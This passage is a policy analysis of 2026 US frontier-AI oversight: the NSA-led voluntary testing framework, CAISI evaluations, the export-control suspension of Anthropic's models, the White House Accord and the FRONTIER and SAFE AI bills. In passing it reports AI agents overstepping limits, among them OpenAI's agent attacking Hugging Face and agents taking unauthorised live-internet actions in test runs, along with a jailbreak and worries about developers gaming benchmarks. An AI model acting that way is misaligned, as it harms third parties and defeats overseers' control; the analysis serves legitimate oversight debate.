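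The New York and Illinois laws are less directly connected to the order. The findings in New York's amended law repeat California's passage on voluntary frameworks almost word for word. Illinois modelled its Act on the California and New York laws, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). By then, states were copying the 10^26 threshold from one another's laws.

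## What has the Trump administration asked of developers instead?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Other developers soon had models with similar abilities, and the Trump administration, which had spent a year removing AI rules, began looking for a way to examine such models before release. It chose voluntary arrangements, through an executive order in June and an accord with six companies in September. In one case, however, it used compulsion, and two of Anthropic's models were offline for more than two weeks.

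### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS. The draft reportedly asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The version he signed on 2 June cut that to 30 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

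*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order leaves it to the agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

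By the same date, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Through it, a developer can ask whether a model under development will be covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it early. Anthropic was already releasing Mythos this way. It had limited the model to a small group that included banks and big technology companies, and it announced another 150 organisations on the day Trump signed the order, Fortune (2026) reported.

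The government can have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. If a company plans to give the partners a model on 1 October, the government could get access on 1 September at the earliest, even if the public release were not until December.

Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can refuse access and still release its model. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA can designate a model whether or not the company takes part. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark, which is a fair objection, although the order attaches no penalty to designation.

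The order also told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm those found and decide which patches are most urgent. This could be very useful to defenders, but it deals with flaws in ordinary software, and officials would learn little from it about the models that find them. A week after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, which left its funding unclear.

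### What the agencies delivered in August

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The administration also kept the framework private, although it is not classified, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

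The public knows the definition only from leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that people briefed at the White House on 4 August described a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". A company can therefore guess that its best model is covered, but it cannot determine this in advance the way it could with a compute threshold.

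The same people said the models would stay in high-security environments during the review, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part. They encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible rather than early versions.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The administration has other reasons for the exemption. On the day officials explained it to developers, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open models, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

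It is uncertain whether anyone has used the framework. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the 4 August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Both reports could be right, since a company can agree in a meeting without signing anything.

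Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models". He did not say which companies were involved or whether any had handed over an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA may want access for more than safety testing. It has reportedly used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA therefore has reasons to want models early beyond its role in deciding which ones are dangerous.

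The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies called for the framework's release that month, arguing in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see it while writing its own rules. There are good reasons to classify a hacking test, because developers could train models to do badly on it and attackers could learn from it, but those reasons don't apply to the rules on confidentiality or the choice of trusted partners.

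### CAISI's testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has been testing models before release since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with it in 2026, joining Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CPO Magazine. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit CAISI's new instructions, and that CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

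Forty evaluations is a substantial record for a voluntary programme, and CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking. But Executive Order 14409 does not mention CAISI. Under the new framework, the NSA decides which models are covered, and Commerce is only consulted, through CAISI's parent agency.

The public may also learn less from CAISI than before. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). If the reports are accurate, the government's tests could still help participating companies, but outsiders would have no independent results to compare with a developer's own system card.

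### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes an export control on one named company without a general rule. The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or making them available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

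Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers to be sure of complying with the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter did not tell the company to cut off Americans, but an online service with very many users cannot easily establish each one's nationality. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5.

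The cause was reportedly a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to RANE (2026), Amazon had given the administration a report on a jailbreak that opened up Mythos 5 in a dangerous way, and officials worried about China getting access.

The government did not publish the directive at first, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted. According to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the directive relied on 50 U.S.C. 4817, a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies. Executive Order 14409 did not prevent this, because its disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorises licensing does not limit powers under other laws.

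Commerce first allowed releases to specific trusted partners, and on 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. That ended the controls after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it would begin restoring access the next day.

The episode showed that the government can act against a model outside the voluntary system. Section 4.2 of the 2023 order never let officials hold back a model, yet the Trump administration in effect withdrew two with a letter. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance. A developer might volunteer a model for testing to avoid a surprise letter later, or it might withhold the model from testing because a bad result could bring the letter sooner.

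### The White House Accord and its deadlines

In July, Hugging Face was hacked during a test for which OpenAI had loosened its model's safeguards, and the hack increased the pressure for federal action. On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading AI companies, and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists xAI instead of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not on either list.

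The signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended). They also promised to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking, to bring in outside assessors, and to have an independent board committee review internal progress reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the agreement was a start.

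The Accord originally had no dates. The White House's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and met the six companies on 3 December. They agreed to the following timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

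| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| appoint an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

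The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. That is a sensible priority after the Hugging Face break-in. The dates are soon, but most of these companies already have safety teams, so the first deadline should be easy to meet.

But hiring an auditor in December proves little because, as Stan points out, the auditor has no deadline. Each company sets its own minimum standards, and the progress reports go to its own board. From 2028, Illinois will require an annual audit with a published result. A company that breaks its own framework there can also be fined. The Accord could still gain some legal force through state law. If a large developer adds the new controls to the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, it must follow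 them or risk a penalty.

### How this compares with the 2023 order

According to the Congressional Research Service, some of the tasks in Executive Order 14409 resemble those in the 2023 order. Both orders treat advanced AI as a dual-use (civilian and military) technology, much as the government treats sensors, lasers and avionics. Under both, the government should see advanced AI early, but the orders use very different means to achieve this.

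| | 2023 order, section 4.2 | Executive Order 14409 | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | voluntary, though the NSA decides which models are covered | voluntary, with no enforcement announced |
| Trigger | training compute, usually 10^26 operations | cyber ability on a classified benchmark | a company's signature |
| Timing | from the planning of a training run onwards | up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | continuous, inside the company |
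| Subject matter | training plans, weights, security, red-team results, clusters | the model itself, tested mainly for hacking | monitoring, internal controls, audits |

The law firm Crowell & Moring considers the 2026 order broader and more far-reaching than Biden's. In *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, it argues that Biden's order made companies report but did not encourage them to share the models themselves before selling them. The firm is right that the 2026 order goes further on access, which lets officials run their own tests, as CAISI's agreements already did. Its claim that the order is broader is harder to defend, because the 2023 order also covered biological weapons, influence operations and self-replication, and made companies report where the model weights were and who held them.

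A benchmark trigger can cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking and exclude a large one that isn't, which addresses Newsom's earlier objection to laws based on size. But only a compute threshold can give the government notice of a training run, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists.

In the previous section's hypothetical, the developer found in June that its model gave novices real help with biological weapons, and released the model on 15 October. Under the 2023 order and the proposed rule, Commerce would have had that finding by 21 August. Under the 2026 order, if the model also went to trusted partners on 15 October, the government's 30 days would begin on 15 September, 25 days later. That would happen only if the company volunteered and the model was good at hacking as well, and NSA testers would have no particular reason to ask about biology.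 A company could approach officials earlier, during development, but nothing requires it to.

Officials might learn more than the order's text suggests. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face probing questions about model architecture, training data and red-team results. The 2023 order required companies to report red-team results, but a company can now decline to answer questions about them.

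### The case for voluntary access, and against it

Cairncross argues that the technology moves too fast for conventional regulation, which would be obsolete within 48 hours of adoption and would strangle the industry. He prefers a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which government and companies exchange information and respond quickly. Forty-eight hours is an exaggeration, since the threshold of 10^26 operations has lasted three years, but detailed safety standards would become outdated quickly. A reporting duty need not, because officials could have changed their questions every quarter under Commerce's 2024 proposal without rewriting the rule. His argument is therefore stronger against fixed standards than against mandatory reporting.

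A stronger argument for the voluntary approach is that cooperating companies can give testers working access, technical help and early warnings that would be hard to specify in a regulation. A company that is forced to help may do only what the law requires. CAISI's evaluations suggest that voluntary testing works with willing developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order.

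Ruling out a licence also avoids the serious danger that officials without enough staff or expertise would delay useful models indefinitely. CPO Magazine quotes the argument that voluntary standards can become requirements in practice over time, as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity standards did once customers, insurers and auditors came to expect them. Arnold & Porter notes that the 2026 order does not mention consequences for companies that do not take part, which leaves agencies room to create incentives.

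A developer may decline to take part, and the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to. The Congressional Research Service lists this first among the possible coverage gaps, along with criteria that are too narrow and a review that is too short to find the risks. Based on what is publicly known, the criteria are already too narrow, because the framework excludes open models and will probably exclude many less advanced ones. The review is also likely to be too short. Thirty days is a third of what the draft proposed, and companies have been told to send models when they are nearly finished, which leaves little time to fix what testers find.

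A review before release would also miss dangers that arise earlier. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. The Accord addresses this problem but relies on companies to monitor themselves. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company ignored them.

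*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that nobody should accept AI systems on faith in an institution, without evidence that others can verify. This applies to the government as much as to the companies. Because the benchmark is classified and the framework is unpublished, Congress and the public cannot easily tell whether a model passed a demanding test, an easy one or none.

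The administration does not regard this as a return to Biden's approach. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) begins its account of Trump's record with the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies, then turns to his December 2025 order against state AI laws. According to Duball, Trump still opposes federal legislation, so for now the Accord provides only the companies' promises.

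## What would the bills in Congress require?

Congress could make the Accord's promises legally binding. By early December 2026, members had proposed several ways to do this, but Congress had enacted none. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the most detailed version, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It would again require developers to report to the Commerce Department. It would also let the department license private auditors and suspend dangerous models, powers that section 4.2 of the 2023 order did not give it.

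### The bills of 2024 and 2025

The first bills built on what the Biden administration was already doing. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which a Senate committee approved in July 2024, would have made the US AI Safety Institute permanent by law but left its testing voluntary. That December, senators led by Mitt Romney proposed a new office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, less than three weeks before Trump revoked the order.

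Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went further in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill, which has not become law, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Anyone developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill would give officials far more information than the 2023 order, which required companies only to report their own test results.

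The House has also worked on narrower measures. In June 2026, its science committee approved an Obernolte bill that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Another House bill, unveiled after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

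### A draft and its rewrite

Obernolte and Trahan first published a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, at the start of June. It also covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Its frontier provisions would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits twice a year, and smaller developers to publish reports on new models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to the commentary *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*.

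Some likely supporters criticized the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law.

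The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the frontier provisions and introduced them as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July. The bill had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would displace less state law than the June draft and has tighter rules on audits and reporting. These changes persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed that draft, to endorse the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

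### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts the developers above it into tiers by revenue and spending. Developers in each tier must also meet all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Financial test, over the past 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | none | transparency reports, incident reports |
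| Large frontier developer | revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | published framework, annual compliance audit, registration, summaries of internal-use risk |
| Very large frontier developer | revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The state laws base their threshold only on revenue, and exempt companies from most duties until their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The bill would cover some of these companies earlier. A start-up that had spent $3 billion on AI over three years, with revenue of $20 million a year, would have total revenue of $60 million, so it would be a large developer under the bill but not in California.

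But a developer with almost no revenue would still be exempt from most duties, however much it spent. *The Best AI Bill* raised this objection to the June draft, citing Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence as an example, and the July bill only partly resolves it. It is hard to see why revenue should matter when the bill already has a spending test. A company that has spent billions on AI can afford to write a safety framework, and a model with no paying customers may be just as dangerous.

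Companies must count their affiliates' revenue and spending along with their own. But the definition of an affiliate covers only control "through an intermediary", so on a literal reading it leaves out a parent company that owns a developer directly. This is presumably a drafting mistake, but it could put a company in a lower tier.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Those improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do that.

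### What developers would report

Many of the proposed reporting duties come from the state laws. Every frontier developer would publish a transparency report when it released a new or substantially modified model. Large developers would also publish a framework, follow it, and send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, unless the department agreed to another schedule. They would join a public register like New York's, with the same rules on naming owners, and renew their entry every year or whenever a frontier model changed owners.

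The bill is stricter than the state laws in several ways. For example, the under secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. In California, a company can apparently comply by saying it never uses outside assessors, but federal officials could disallow that answer.

Commerce would also receive an unredacted copy of anything a developer redacted before publishing, so officials would still see dangerous details that the public could not, as under the 2023 order. The transparency report would have to cover "each assessment" of catastrophic risk made under the framework, and its results, which would give developers less room to publish a general summary that omits a few alarming results.

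A developer could delay publishing the report if, for security reasons, it first released the model to a limited group under confidentiality, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It would still have to send the report to Commerce by the start of that limited release. This exception is sensible because the government would have the report while the public waited for it.

The largest improvement is in incident reports. The bill lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the state laws, but the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control of a model would count even if no one were hurt. The developer would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. It would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face hack, which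 California did not consider reportable, would probably have qualified as a loss of control, although the bill doesn't define that term.

The definition of catastrophic risk is also slightly broader than in the state laws. It includes help with making or releasing a "cyber weapon", even when humans direct the attack, so a developer could less easily produce a risk assessment that doesn't test whether its model helps human hackers.

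Commerce could pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to any state attorney general who opted in. Those attorneys general could also enforce the reporting duties in court, though a federal case over the same violation would take priority. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that went 30 days without filing a required report could owe up to $30 million, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's penalty.

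The bill would do less than California's law in two respects. It would not protect whistleblowers, and it would penalise developers' false statements only in transparency reports (if made knowingly), registration statements, and very large developers' reports to Commerce on their outside assessments. California bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

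### Two kinds of audit

Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. The weakness, as with the similar Illinois audit, is that a company with a vague framework passes easily.

For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act would add a second, more demanding check by an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a federal licence. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough, including for models the company used only in-house. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing the tests and methods it would use. Commerce would approve the plan only if every element was adequate.

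The developer would choose an IVO and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the developer and Commerce at the same time, so the developer could not persuade the IVO to soften its findings before officials saw them. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or would do about any recommendations, and the IVO would have seven days to judge whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send Commerce its response and the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

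If new information made an earlier finding wrong, the IVO would have seven days to issue a supplementary report. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

The IVO would have to decide whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as a comparison of costs and benefits, taking probability and size into account. In its simplest form, a model passes if

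anticipated benefit > probability of catastrophe × size of catastrophe.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. Now suppose a $100 million safeguard would cut the chance to 0.1 per cent. It would prevent $9 billion of expected damage, but the definition does not require it because the model passes without it. A better test would also require the company to take every precaution worth its cost. Another difficulty is that nobody knows how to estimate these probabilities well, and the people who might die in a catastrophe are mostly not the ones who receive the benefits.

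An IVO would have some reason to be strict. Commerce would have to revoke its licence if a model the IVO had verified later fell short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That is an improvement on an ordinary audit, where the main pressure on the auditor comes from the client. But an IVO would have very few clients, all of them rich companies, and losing one might put it out of business.

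The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would take on the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. However, an IVO that was merely careless would risk only its licence.

The more immediate problem is that hardly any of these organisations exist yet. The duty to hire one begins a year after Commerce licenses the first IVO that can take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have until 28 August to write the licensing rules. If it then issued the first licence in December, developers would have until December 2028 to hire an IVO. If it never issued a licence, the duty would never begin. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible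 Innovation, argues that the government should do the verification itself until a private market develops. This seems right for the first few years, since CAISI already tests models before release.

The bill itself would not require developers to follow an IVO's recommendations. They would have to reply to them, and could be fined for failing to reply or for misrepresenting what they have done, but the bill does not list rejecting the advice as a violation. Commerce might be able to require compliance when it writes the rules. Otherwise, officials could overrule a developer only if the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

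### The power to suspend a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The first stage, a provisional order, would require only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. The second, a final order, would require a written finding with reasons and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, making a new finding for each renewal.

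A developer served with a provisional order on 1 March, for example, would already have had notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary had decided there was no time. The developer could ask for a hearing until 11 March. If it asked on that day, the Secretary would have to decide by 10 April. The Secretary would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order would lapse on 15 April. If the Secretary issued a final order on 14 April, that order would last until 13 July.

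Before a final order, the developer could challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. After a final order, it could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if, for example, it was arbitrary or unlawful. Violating an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

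The orders would also apply to fine-tuned versions of the suspended model and, unless the Secretary decided otherwise, to later models trained substantially on its outputs. Without this rule, a company could get around a suspension by slightly modifying the model.

The trigger is defined too loosely. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Such a chance can be present for years without any disaster being close, so a cautious Secretary could call the risk from almost any very capable model "present". However, the heading and the short time limits suggest that the sponsors had emergencies in mind.

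The bill would also restrain the government. These orders would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That looks like a response to June 2026, when Commerce used an export control to take two Anthropic models offline, though the sponsors had also included other safeguards against misuse. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, and Commerce would have to publish final orders, with redactions.

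It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the Anthropic episode. Officials were reportedly worried about China gaining access to the models, and they could describe a similar letter as protecting exports instead of preventing a catastrophe. Even if they had used the bill's procedure, Anthropic might not have gained much, because it could have spent all 18 days of the controls waiting for a decision on its hearing.

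### Which duties of the 2023 order would return?

The FRONTIER Act would again make the federal government the main recipient of developers' reports, but it would not require developers to report everything the order did.

| Element of the 2023 order | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|
| Reports to the federal government | Restored, with a new under secretary as recipient |
| Notice of planned and ongoing training | Missing: the register lists companies, not training runs |
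| Red-team results | Mostly restored, but due at release |
| Security of weights | Changed: part of a published framework, with federal minimum requirements |
| Ownership and possession of weights | Partly restored: the company's main owners, and an updated entry when a model changes hands |
| Lower threshold for biological models | Missing |
| Large computing clusters | Missing |
| Foreign customers' training runs | Missing |

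Under the bill, a large developer would have to register to develop a frontier model, and the Secretary could suspend a training run. For very large developers, an IVO could examine work in progress and report on it to Commerce. But officials would have no reliable way of knowing that a dangerous run was under way, because no developer would have to announce a run in advance, and a company becomes a frontier developer only once it has started training a model above the threshold.

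The order's cluster reports would have helped with this, because a developer cannot hide a large training run from officials who know where all the large clusters are and ask what they are being used for. The lack of these reports matters most for companies that break the rules or that nobody has heard of, since officials would be watching the companies already on the register anyway.

The hypothetical company from the earlier comparison shows the difference. It made its biological finding on 10 June 2028, and thieves stole its weights on 20 July. This example assumes that the company had spent $4 billion on AI development, which makes it a large developer but not a very large one, and that it discovered the theft at once.

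Commerce would not be told when training started. It would learn of the theft by 23 July, about a month sooner than was likely under the order and its proposed rule. But it might not learn of the biological finding until the model's release on 15 October, when the company published its transparency report and sent the unredacted version. Under the order, it would have had the finding by 21 August. The bill is therefore better than the order for emergencies but worse for early warning, at least for companies below the top tier. If the company had spent over $10 billion, an IVO might have found the result in the summer and told officials.

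### The November revisions and the SAFE AI Act

Trahan announced a tougher version of the bill on 19 November 2026. Her office released a summary of each section and said the full text would follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, gives three main changes:

- independent evaluators would have "embedded access" to the largest AI companies;
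- developers would have to report near misses as well as critical safety incidents;
- the government could order specific corrective actions, or pause a model, if a developer failed to control catastrophic risk adequately.

The third change would fill the gap in the July bill between a recommendation that a company can reject and an order that can be issued only when danger is imminent. It would bring the bill much closer to a licensing system, because a developer could keep a model in use only while officials considered its safeguards adequate. Near-miss reports would give officials evidence from failures that did no harm, such as an attempted theft of model weights that the company stopped. Trahan says the update also responds to the threat of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems with little human involvement.

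On the same day, a different group of House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, and would create civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

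These are largely the same tools as in the FRONTIER Act. The clearest difference is that states could go further than the SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling", whereas the July FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding their own duties on the subjects it covers. Maloy likewise said the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and in their press release they called it the boldest and most comprehensive bill of its kind to date.

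Democrats proposed other approaches in October. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework for catastrophic AI risks, and a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability would work quite differently from reporting. It would give companies a reason to prevent harm without officials having to know the right precautions, but victims could not sue until the harm had happened, and few companies could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

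### Too weak or too intrusive?

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act like its flexibility. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. He favours it because it would license organisations (IVOs) to judge whether a company's framework is adequate, instead of writing technical standards into law. This approach could also address Cairncross's complaint that conventional rules become obsolete too fast, because an IVO could change its tests as models changed and would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

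Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent auditing of AI developers, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but wanted some improvements, according to Capitol Releases. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, stressed how few companies it would affect.

Many safety advocates want the government to take a larger role. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, wrote to Senate leaders with three minimum conditions for a federal law: the government, rather than the companies, should set binding safety standards; independent audits should be mandatory; and states should remain free to go beyond the federal rules.

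The July bill meets the coalition's condition on audits, fails the one on state law, and partly meets the one on standards. Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but each developer would still choose its own risk thresholds, and each IVO would propose its own methods. One IVO might consider a model safe enough to release when another would not, and a developer could hire the more lenient one. The coalition's condition on standards would avoid this, but officials would need to know enough now to write good standards. Either way, I expect the first federal standards to borrow heavily from the companies' frameworks, because there are few other examples to draw on.

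The opposite objection, that the bill gives officials too much power, applies most strongly to the emergency orders. A Secretary could shut down a company's main product for weeks on a preliminary judgment, and the company would have to wait for a final order before most courts could help. The export controls on Anthropic make this a practical concern. The bill could reasonably let a court review a provisional order quickly, perhaps within a week, and define imminent risk more narrowly. Critics of the 2023 order, who thought even a duty to report test results went too far, would presumably object to much of the rest of the bill too.

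The objection is weaker against the reporting duties, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford to write a framework and hire an auditor. Most of the leading developers already do similar work for the states. The bill would, by design, give them less control over what the government finds out.

### Status and prospects

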